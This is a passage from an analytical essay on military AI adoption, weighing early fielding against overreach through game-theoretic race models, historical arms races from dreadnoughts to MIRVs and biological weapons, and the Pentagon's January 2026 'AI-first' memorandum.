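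The comparison with Tesla is too generous to an army at peace, however. Tesla's cars drive every day on the roads they were built for, so their errors show up quickly. A peacetime army learns mostly from exercises, where nobody is really trying to deceive it. Ukraine has improved its drones quickly because it is at war, and many of them can now steer themselves over the last few hundred metres when Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A peacetime army that fields software early takes on some of the same risks but learns much less. Smith and MacDonald are less reckless than their slogan suggests, because they also call premature adoption a serious threat to American values and want a debate on ethics before soldiers use the weapons. But they don't explain how to tell an acceptable risk from a premature one.

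### Scharre on American forces

Scharre argues for speed even though he doesn't expect it to produce a lasting technical lead. For decades American forces relied on weapons nobody else had, such as stealth aircraft. He argues that drones and AI will give them no such advantage, because drones are cheap and commercial AI spreads around the world before the military can absorb it. The United States will keep its military lead only if it uses the same technology better than its rivals do.

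Scharre's evidence comes largely from earlier technologies. The political scientist Stephen Biddle studied land wars between 1956 and 1992 and found that the technology gap between the two sides averaged less than three years. If most enemies have similar weapons, methods matter more, and Scharre thinks pride often keeps the armed services from adopting better methods. The US Navy, for example, could have put stealthy combat drones on its carriers but chose drones that refuel crewed fighters. Scharre says this choice protected pilots' jobs but left the carriers with less reach.

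The history of the aircraft carrier is better evidence for adopting a technology well than for adopting it first. Britain lost its early lead in carriers partly because it put the Royal Air Force in charge of naval aviation. The United States and Japan overtook it, which makes the carrier one of the clearer cases of a second-mover advantage. But both countries had been experimenting with their own carriers for years before they needed them in a war.

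Scharre thinks the United States might stretch a three-month lead in AI to eighteen months by withholding some models and cracking down on distillation. He says it should use that time to experiment and to change its organisation and doctrine. But eighteen months would not have been long enough to take CJADC2 from its start to worldwide deployment. Scharre recognises that speed alone won't be enough, and also calls for better testing and training.

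### A worked example

A simple formula can show where the disagreement lies. Let *a* be the battlefield advantage a force gains each year by fielding a system now instead of waiting, *v* the value of what it learns by using the system, *p* the chance of a serious failure in a given year, and *L* the loss from that failure. The yearly gain from fielding early is then *a* + *v* − *pL*. The numbers below are invented.

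| Case | *a* | *v* | *p* | *L* | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure is unlikely, use teaches nothing | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 30 | +1 |
| Failure is twice as likely, use teaches nothing | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 30 | −2 |
| Failure is twice as likely, use teaches a lot | 4 | 3 | 0.2 | 30 | +1 |

The two camps argue most about *v*. Someone who worries about brittle software and someone who fears falling behind could agree that the yearly risk of failure is 20 percent and still reach opposite conclusions, because one sets *v* at 0 and the other at 3. They also argue about *p*, but testing can narrow that disagreement. What an army will learn is much harder to measure in advance.

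*v* should include only what an army could not learn in some other way. If the army could learn two-thirds of the same lessons from field experiments and from watching a rival, *v* falls from 3 to 1 and the gain becomes −1. Plummer, who proposes experimenting continually while delaying any reorganisation, is in effect betting that this fraction is large, while Smith and MacDonald are betting that it is small.

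The sum treats each year separately, but learning can make failures rarer over time. Suppose the early adopter learns nothing from use for three years, and then its risk of failure halves from 0.2 to 0.1. It loses 2 a year for the first three years, or 6 in total, and then needs six years of gaining 1 a year to recover. A rival that joins in the fourth year and starts at the lower risk avoids that loss. If the rival starts at the higher risk because it could not learn from the other army's mistakes, it loses the same 6 three years later.

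The sum also averages over failures, which is reasonable for faulty supply software but less so for a mistake that starts a war, because a state that loses such a war may not survive to benefit from later gains.

### Two models of a race

Game theorists have built more careful models, although these mostly concern a race to build one very powerful AI, not the spread of ordinary software through an army. In the best known, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), several teams compete to build the first such AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can improve its chances by lowering *s*. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

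A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning with an AI that works is worth 1. Losing to a team whose AI works is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *se*, so the cut adds *εse*/*μ*. But each of the *n* teams already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds to the risk of disaster, which lowers the expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when every team's safety is *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is greater than 1, every team chooses full safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice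 alone.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If there are two teams but they are only half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), the chance of disaster falls to zero.

More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team case with full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from one-half to two-thirds if each team knows its own capability, and stays there if each also knows the other's. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A leader that is barely ahead drops nearly all precautions, because the team behind could otherwise overtake it by dropping its own, while a leader far ahead can be careful. If the model is right, distillation increases the danger for both powers by keeping the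 leader's margin small.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risks. One country builds AGI first and gets a payoff of *A*, and the other adopts it afterwards and gets a smaller payoff, *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x*, less than one-half, of being first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the added danger.

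Accelerating while the other country does not brings an extra (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs *c*. If the gain is larger than the cost, the countries are in the same Prisoner's Dilemma that Jervis described for arming, and both accelerate. If the cost is larger, they are in a coordination game. Each will keep to the baseline if it expects the other to do so, and will accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate. Take *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, again invented, which makes the gain 12. One country's expected payoffs are then:

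| What the countries do | If *c* = 5 | If *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 70 | 70 |
| Only this country accelerates | 77 | 52 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 40 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 53 | 28 |

With a cost of 5, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. With a cost of 30, it is better only if the rival accelerates too, so a country needs some way to check what its rival is doing. Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the baseline pace gives higher payoffs in the meantime. A threat to accelerate forever if the other side does so once can then be enough to keep both from accelerating.

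### What the models leave out

In both models, a disaster hurts everyone, so a careful country suffers from its careless rival's accident and gains nothing from its own caution. In the table, when one country accelerates alone, the careful country ends up 24 points behind, however much harm the danger does. Treating the harm as shared is reasonable for an AI that escapes human control, but not for a targeting system that fails in snow, since most of that damage falls on the army that fielded it.

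The result changes if the cost of 30 falls only on the country that accelerates. If it accelerates alone, it gets 52 and its careful rival gets 58. The careful country ends up ahead, though worse off than the 70 it would have had if neither had hurried. At a cost of 20, the hasty country gets 62 and stays ahead. It has still overreached, because it would have done better by going slower, but its rival has not gained. An older model, *To regulate or not* (2019), puts the risk on unsafe developers alone and distinguishes races that end soon from those that take many steps.

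Abraham and colleagues note that their game omits second-mover advantage. If being second were worth more than being first, each country in the game would keep to the baseline pace whatever the other did. They also combine the payoff from building AGI with the payoff from using it, which leaves out the case that matters most for military AI, where a country builds AGI second but is the first to adopt it.

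The countries in their basic game also choose only once, without seeing each other's choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that racing makes a rival more likely to race. A government should therefore compare a world where both race with one where both might not, which makes racing look much less attractive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further, arguing that states which put survival first face a problem of trust, not a Prisoner's Dilemma. RAND has also published a bleaker model, Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Both do so when the game is played once, and repeating it makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse.

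*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms improving a technology, where each improvement raises the chance of a disaster that ruins both. Either firm can stop at any time. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster comes. With better but still imperfect monitoring, each firm wants to stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model might also apply to states such as the United States and China. Their result is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because that finding concerns knowledge of a rival's strength, which can make a leader reckless. Knowing that the rival has stopped makes it safe to stop as well.

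All these models assume that players calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put real people in a similar position. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but each unsafe choice added to a risk borne only by the person who made it, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Participants' attitudes to risk did not fully explain who chose the unsafe option. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. Volunteers differ from defence ministries, which have staff to work out the odds and face rivals who could invade. But the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a state planning to wait and learn from others will do so once it sees a rival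 pull ahead.

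## What do past arms races show about pressing ahead and holding back?

Writers on AI often argue from earlier weapons, where governments also had to choose between hurrying and waiting. They look mostly to arms races, in which rivals quickly build up their forces in response to one another. Five cases bear on that choice: battleships before 1914, the atomic bomb, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, missiles with several warheads, and biological weapons. Races become famous when they end badly or nearly do, so such cases can show how a state comes to overreach, or what happens to one that holds back, but not how often either occurs.

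### Battleships

Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet. Bönker (2015) explains in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the fleet, wanted two large warships for every three British ones. Under his "risk theory", the fleet only had to be able to do enough damage that Britain, even after a victory, would be exposed to other navies. Tirpitz expected this risk to make Britain avoid a war and accept Germany as an equal imperial power.

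In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was faster and carried more heavy guns than any earlier battleship. Germany began building similar ships, three a year under a 1906 law and four a year under a 1908 law. In 1909, amid public alarm that Germany was secretly building even faster, Britain began a huge construction programme, and its Liberal government raised taxes to pay for it. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought-type ships finished or under construction and Germany had 26, four short of the 30 that Tirpitz's ratio would have required.

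Germany overreached in the sense that it paid for a fleet too small to do what Tirpitz wanted. Bönker thinks clear-headed observers in both countries saw almost at once that Britain would win, because it could raise the money more easily. German critics wanted their government to put the army first again. But Tirpitz could veto any deal with Britain, and he blocked agreements that successive chancellors sought.

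It is less clear that the fleet pushed Britain towards Germany's enemies. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and Snyder counts these agreements among Britain's responses to the German build-up. According to Bönker, however, British naval planners worried mainly about France and Russia until after 1906. He lists the agreements and Japan's destruction of the Russian fleet among the reasons their attention then turned to Germany. The German navy probably did more to strengthen these friendships later than to create them. By 1912, Britain had promised to send 150,000 men to France if needed, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race*.

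Britain did not overreach by building HMS Dreadnought, because it gave up an advantage that it was about to lose anyway. The ship made older battleships nearly obsolete, and Britain owned far more of those than anyone else, so Germany could compete in a new class of ship where it started only slightly behind. But holding back would not have kept the older ships valuable, because the American and Japanese navies were already planning ships with a similar armament. Britain then used its shipyards and tax revenue to gain an advantage in the new class.

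Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, use the Anglo-German naval race as a model for AI. They call it an "indefinite race", one with no finish line, in which each side's position always matters and the side that is behind can always catch up. They conclude that the United States must stay ahead of China continuously, since even brief Chinese parity might tempt Xi Jinping to move against Taiwan before the chance disappeared. Their history is careless in places. They say Germany had four dreadnoughts to Britain's two by 1908, but the first German one entered service in 1909. A bigger problem for their argument is that Britain did stay ahead, and war came anyway. Bönker does not think the naval race caused the decision for war, but he thinks losing it made German elites panic about their country's place as a world power, and that this panic was a necessary condition for their brinkmanship in July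 1914. So a rival that expects to stay behind may be as dangerous as one that has briefly caught up.

The naval race supports the idea that a hasty power can weaken itself, but Britain, the rival that gained, built more ships faster rather than holding back. Battleships took years to build in yards that foreigners could watch, so the Admiralty could work out how many to order. No government has that advantage with AI. Battleships also mattered less than both navies had assumed. According to an editor's note in Prasad and Welch's essay, navies before 1914 had underinvested in submarines.

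Some of the history is also in dispute. LSE's *Are Sino-US relations really comparable to the WWI era Anglo-German rivalry?* traces the version of the Anglo-German rivalry that commentators use today to books Arthur Marder published in 1940 and 1961. Many historians of the Royal Navy now think the German threat mattered less to British policy. A challenger also does not have to lose a naval race. *Admiral Tirpitz’ Lesson for China* argues that China has already outbuilt the whole US Navy, something Tirpitz never came close to doing to the British.

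### The atomic bomb

The United States began its atomic bomb project as a race against Germany, which soon dropped out. Physicists such as Leó Szilárd urged the government to build the bomb because they feared that Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, would build it first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans did not know this and went ahead with the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 percent of US output in 1944. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the bomb was ready. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition that Szilárd had circulated, asking that the United States use the bomb only after Japan had refused to surrender. The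 United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki three weeks later.

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) cites the Manhattan Project in a warning about AI. It accepts that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew, but argues that better intelligence could have freed the money for other weapons and delayed the nuclear age. It also argues that the Soviet Union could not have tested its first bomb as early as August 1949 without stealing American secrets. *Are you really in a race?* likewise presents Szilárd as a cautionary tale for people who work on AI. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* adds that a project that looks profitable in isolation may not be once rivals react.

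In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to develop artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

In 1942 the Manhattan Project was a sensible precaution, because a German monopoly on the atomic bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified the expense. The project is harder to defend as a race after Germany's defeat, when work continued at full pace even though nobody else was close to a bomb. A programme that starts because of a rival needs a rule for what to do if the rival drops out, and this one seems not to have had one.

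It is hard to say whether the Manhattan Project left the United States weaker. The country had a nuclear monopoly for four years, then faced an enemy with the same weapon. But the Soviet Union might eventually have built a bomb without the American example, and Americans would have been less safe if only the Soviets had had one.

Unlike the bomb, AI has no single point at which a state either has it or doesn't. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief makes this objection to Washington's current strategy and argues that the arms control of the later Cold War is the better precedent. The commission's proposal assumes that general intelligence would be a threshold like the first nuclear test, but nobody knows whether it would be.

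The rival's progress is also easier to judge this time. American planners in 1942 had to guess at a secret German project, but Chinese companies publish many of their models, so anyone can test how far behind they are. Planners would be more likely to misjudge a secret military programme.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and then launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a similar rocket. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling dangerously behind. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about his missile factories. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted in 1958 that by 1961 the Soviets would have 1,000 ICBMs and the United States 70. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

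The 1961 US National Intelligence Estimate found four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND and shared the fear of a Soviet lead in missiles, describes in his 2017 memoir how the gap turned out to favor the United States. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' retelling, the US Army and Navy had doubted that the Soviets were ahead, but officials sidelined them and kept the true figures secret for years.

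The Bulletin argues that warnings about an "AI gap" with China are similarly exaggerated. It uses the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that does not suit a state's actual security situation. It also cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who says that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake, so one country's bluff could lead others to spend heavily on copying something that does not work. Khrushchev's boasts had a similar effect. *Do We Have an AI Gap?*, a trade-press commentary, also compares current warnings about China with the Cold War claims.

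The American missile programme was a response to a false alarm, but a slower one would not necessarily have left the country safer. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first and would probably have built more whatever the Americans did. The Bulletin's strongest point is that hurrying brought forward the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The American lead also created a danger that became visible in 1962, when Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Many historians think he was partly trying to make up for his weakness in ICBMs. Like Germany before 1914, the Soviet Union took the greater risk when it was losing the arms race.

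During the scare, President Eisenhower doubted the gap because he had seen photographs from secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, and he resisted the largest demands for new spending. He was right, but he could not publish his evidence without revealing the flights, and his critics mistook his caution for complacency.

Photographs from the first spy satellites did much to settle the argument over the missile gap. Satellites can't photograph AI capabilities in the same way, so a false alarm about AI could last much longer. The missile gap also can't show that any particular alarm is false. In 2022 the Bulletin could point to a comfortable American lead in AI research, chips and talent. The lead in chips has lasted better than the lead in models. A reader who discounted every warning about China because of the missile gap would have been surprised by how fast Chinese models improved.

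### Several warheads on one missile

By 1970 the United States was ready to deploy missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets, a technology known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). According to Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, his country had not begun to test it. The two governments were negotiating limits on nuclear weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), so the Americans could have tried to ban MIRVs while they were ahead.

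According to Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), the Nixon administration offered to ban MIRVs, which let one missile carry several separately aimed warheads, but on conditions it knew Moscow would reject. These included inspecting Soviet air-defence missiles and dismantling early-warning radars. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, teased him about how clever it was to propose banning something that only the other side had. The 1972 agreements strictly limited missile defences but left MIRVs alone. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975, on missiles that were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads.

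An example with invented numbers shows why this was dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it.

| Warheads on each missile | Missiles needed to attack all 1,000 silos | Attacker's missiles left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | None (it has only 1,000) |
| 4 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 200 | 800 |

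With one warhead on each missile, an attacker that fired everything it had would destroy about half of the enemy's silos and have nothing left. With ten on each, it could attack every silo using a fifth of its missiles. Both sides then have a reason to fire first in a crisis, since the side that waits may lose its missiles on the ground.

Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of MIRVs more carefully, and in 1979 that the United States and the Soviet Union would both have been better off without them. Krepon is somewhat skeptical, since Kissinger had warned Nixon in a July 1970 memo that American silos would become vulnerable once the Soviets deployed MIRVs too. Kissinger accepted the risk because the Soviets were adding 200 to 300 missiles a year and the Pentagon badly wanted MIRVs to offset them.

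This case fits the idea of a second-mover advantage best of the five. The United States led for a few years, declined to freeze its lead, and then faced a rival with the same technology and bigger missiles to put it on. But the Soviet Union moved second because it was behind, not out of caution, and it built up as fast as it could. Nobody knows whether it would have accepted a ban on fairer terms.

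Writers on AI have said little about the episode. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the extra warheads among American attempts to gain an advantage and suggests that a similar history is unfolding with AI, but it does not develop the comparison. The episode is still a useful test of the argument about overreach. A state that leads in some military use of AI will face Kissinger's temptation to refuse limits while it is ahead, but it will find limits harder to agree on. A new missile needs flight tests, which the other side can observe, so a ban on testing MIRVs would have been fairly easy to check, whereas software tests leave no such trace.

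### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the biologist Matthew Meselson with persuading him to give up toxins as well some months later. The United States had finished destroying its stocks by mid-1971, according to the University of Maryland's CISSM (2013). The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

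At about the time of Nixon's announcement, Soviet leaders secretly decided to start a new biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971. The programme used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains. Its civilian arm, Biopreparat, worked on weapons against people under the code name Ferment and against animals and plants under the code name Ekology. President Boris Yeltsin ended the programme and admitted in 1992 that it had violated the treaty, though Russian officials have since gone back to denying it.

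The Soviet Union did not match American restraint on biological weapons, and that restraint may have had little influence on Moscow. Zilinskas argues that Soviet biology was backward, and that scientists who wanted to introduce genetic engineering sought the military's support. This fits the pattern Snyder describes, in which a domestic group gains from a weapon and presents it as a national need.

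The United States also undermined its own signal. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff describes how a double agent gave Moscow false reports that a secret American programme had survived Nixon's announcement. How much these reports mattered is unknown, because the relevant Soviet documents are still classified and the scientists who talked had no access to top-level decisions.

The Soviet Union gained little by cheating. It could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, and it never used them in a war with the United States. The programme did harm Soviet citizens in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States could still deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The biological weapons Nixon gave up therefore met Jervis's first condition for cooperation, which was that being exploited should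 do a state little harm.

AI researchers use the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons as a model for limits on military AI, but the one-sided restraint behind it has received less attention. The United States gave up its biological weapons while the Soviet Union secretly kept a programme, and the United States did not fall behind militarily. Limits on military AI would also be hard to verify, because a state can hide a forbidden programme in computers that do peaceful work, just as it can in laboratories. But American planners doubted that biological weapons would be of much use in a war, and few planners think that about AI. A state that gave up AI for targeting while its rival secretly kept it could lose a great deal.

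### Ferguson's two analogies

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) uses the history of nuclear weapons to argue that the United States should restrain itself. By June 2026, when he wrote, Anthropic had recently developed Mythos, a model that found security flaws in widely used software, one of them 27 years old. Anthropic expected others to match it within six to 18 months. Ferguson compares this period of American lead to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

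Ferguson's second comparison is with the Cuban Missile Crisis. He argues that China cannot be sure Washington will hold back as President Truman did in the 1940s, so it may act before an American cyberattack can cripple it. Its most obvious move would be against Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's best chips. China might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to fight over that claim. Ferguson proposes an agreement that includes AI arms control, as Kissinger and Allison proposed earlier in *The Path to AI Arms Control*. He wants the two powers to stop models like Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of the bomb.

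The naval race and the missile gap partly support Ferguson, since in both a state that felt it was falling behind became more reckless. His main analogy, the American nuclear monopoly, supports him less, because the Soviet Union did not attack during it. Ferguson credits Truman's restraint, but a state without the bomb had good reasons of its own not to attack one that had it. China today has nuclear weapons and could be bolder, which makes his warning more plausible but the comparison with the 1940s less exact. He also has no direct evidence that Chinese leaders think this way, and infers it from their position and from an article in which the head of state security called for protecting strategic assets.

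Ferguson expects China to want an agreement because it is behind, but he acknowledges that the Soviets refused to discuss limits until they had caught up. They had earlier rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the view that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

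Yet in 1970 the Soviets were behind in MIRVs and wanted a ban, and the Americans avoided one. Both episodes make sense if the weaker side accepts limits that stop the leader from using its advantage and rejects limits that make the advantage permanent. In a statement Ferguson quotes, Anthropic has called for the United States to lock in a lead of one to two years. Beijing would probably see an agreement with that aim the way Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

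### What researchers take from the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the years around the invention of the bomb. Others study deterrence, treaties and inspection bodies, or safety rules for nuclear power stations. She finds that many acknowledge large differences between nuclear technology and AI but still treat the comparison as useful.

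She describes three uses for nuclear history. First, nuclear strategy gives people terms, such as deterrence and stability, for describing how the AI contest resembles and differs from the Cold War. Second, the history shows what not to try. In one work she reviews, Toby Ord finds that Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and concludes that a leading AI project could not count on a long private head start to make its system safe. Third, the Baruch Plan and similar proposals show that governments once seriously considered giving up control of their most powerful weapon, which makes bold ideas about AI easier to discuss.

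The review supports the analogy less than it first appears to. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case, and someone who thought the comparison worthless would have been unlikely to write a paper that qualified. She also repeats a warning from two of the works that there has been only one nuclear age and it cannot be rerun. If American restraint had failed in 1948, or if MIRVs had led to a war, the same researchers would draw different lessons from very similar decisions.

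### Counting, companies and many uses

In 1909 a British politician could demand more battleships by comparing two numbers, but AI can't be counted like ships. *AI and Arms Races*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, points out that there are so many statistics about AI, and so little agreement on which of them matter for strategy, that someone who selects carefully can support almost any story. Deployed systems, research spending and business adoption would each give a different picture. A state that can't tell whether it is ahead can't tell when it has enough, and it is easy to persuade people that a gap exists when it doesn't.

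Secrecy adds to the problem. MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019) reports his view that the other side's ignorance is a weapon in AI, so states will be reluctant to share information. Chips are the main exception, because they are physical objects made in a few factories. Some researchers in Hatz's review therefore want to monitor chips as inspectors monitor uranium. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips emit no radiation and are harder to detect, and that controlling chips may no longer stop a finished model from spreading once it is released. Counting chips would also not show what an army had learned to do with its software.

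Private companies build most of the leading AI, mostly for customers other than governments. Companies also built warships before 1914, and Bönker shows that the industry pressed both governments to keep building, but navies ordered the ships and decided what kind to build. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) puts private American investment in AI at nearly $300 billion in 2025 and federal AI contracts in 2026 at just over $7 billion. The private investment is about 1 percent of US output, more than twice the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. A government could slow its own army's use of AI without slowing the technology much. To do more, it would have to restrain the companies, which are racing one another as well as China. The companies' statements can also alarm a foreign government, even when they do not reflect official policy.

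Unlike a battleship or a MIRV, AI has many uses. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose technologies have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons have. They cite the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. Its makers designed it for merchant shipping, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. OpenAI sells general-purpose AI, so it has an interest in this view, though historians of technology make similar arguments. If the view is right, restraint is much harder than it was with anthrax, because nobody would give up a medical or commercial tool to reassure a rival, and any limit has to fall on particular uses.

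AI's many uses also change the cost of overreach. Germany had little other use for its surplus battleships, but a country that built too many data centres for its armed forces could rent them to its companies if there were enough civilian demand. Ferguson calculates that if American firms invest $9 trillion over five years, as some forecasts suggest, they would need about $2.7 trillion a year in revenue to earn a 10 percent return, and he doubts that they will get it. If he is right, the United States could suffer the kind of waste that Kennedy worried about even with very little military spending on AI.

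## What has rapid adoption brought the United States so far?

The United States has decided that moving slowly with military AI is more dangerous than moving quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI as fast as it could, and within two months American forces were using it in a war with Iran. It is hard to judge what those forces have gained, because most public accounts of the systems in use come from unnamed officials, and none includes an error rate.

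### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth gave the order in a six-page memorandum dated 9 January, which commits the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). The department issued two related memoranda the same day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

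Hegseth tells the department to become AI-first by asking how it would have designed its procedures and tactics if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuilding them that way, rather than only adding software to existing work. A month earlier, Plummer had advised the Pentagon to put off this kind of redesign.

The memorandum starts seven projects. One develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to help with work ranging from campaign planning to strikes. Another is meant to turn technical intelligence into new weapons "in hours not years". A third gives AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. Each project has a single leader, who reports progress every month and had six months to produce a first demonstration. Every service and major command had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own. Exercises that make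 no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

Hegseth also lists "blockers" to remove, including limits on data sharing, security approvals for new software, testing and certification, and the rules for contracts and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. An office that refuses a request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official. The department's AI office must arrange with suppliers to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat deployment within that time as a primary criterion.

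Hegseth writes that the department must accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He does not define the term, which usually means that an AI system does not reliably do what its developers or users intend, and he does not estimate either risk. In the notation of the worked example above, he assumes that the battlefield advantage *a* plus the learning *v* exceeds the expected loss *pL*.

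Parts of the strategy would make that assumption more likely to hold. Hegseth wants soldiers to try systems in the field, report faults within days and receive corrections quickly, which should raise *v*. But he orders monthly reports on how fast each project deploys its systems. He also asks for measures of use and "mission impact", but never for error rates. A project leader who spent an extra month looking for failures would fall behind on the monthly deployment figures and might have little to show for it.

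The 30-day rule can also make errors harder to catch, because operators learn through use where a model tends to go wrong, and a new version may go wrong somewhere else. For example, an analyst may have learned to double-check one kind of vehicle, only for the update to identify that vehicle well and misread bridges instead. Still, newer models usually make fewer mistakes overall, and Hegseth is right that a force working with models a year out of date loses some capability.

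Officials justify the hurry by arguing that the Pentagon has been slow for years. Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, says it has historically used too little AI. Plumb and Horowitz complained similarly about pilot projects that never spread. Large bureaucracies seldom move as fast as they are ordered to, so a demand for reckless speed might produce only reasonable speed. The memorandum therefore shows that the department accepted a higher risk of the first kind of overreach, fielding unreliable systems, but whether it has overreached depends on what happened afterwards.

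### GenAI.mil and the new suppliers

The quickest visible result is GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's staff access to commercial AI models. Hegseth unveiled it in December 2025, a few weeks before the memorandum. According to the department's own figures, reported in TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, more than 1.3 million people used it within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts.

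That is over 40 percent of the staff, a very fast start by Pentagon standards. But most of them can't have used it much, since even 50 million prompts would come to fewer than two a week per user. The figures show that the department can distribute a tool quickly, but not whether the tool has changed how the force works, saved anyone time or led to better decisions.

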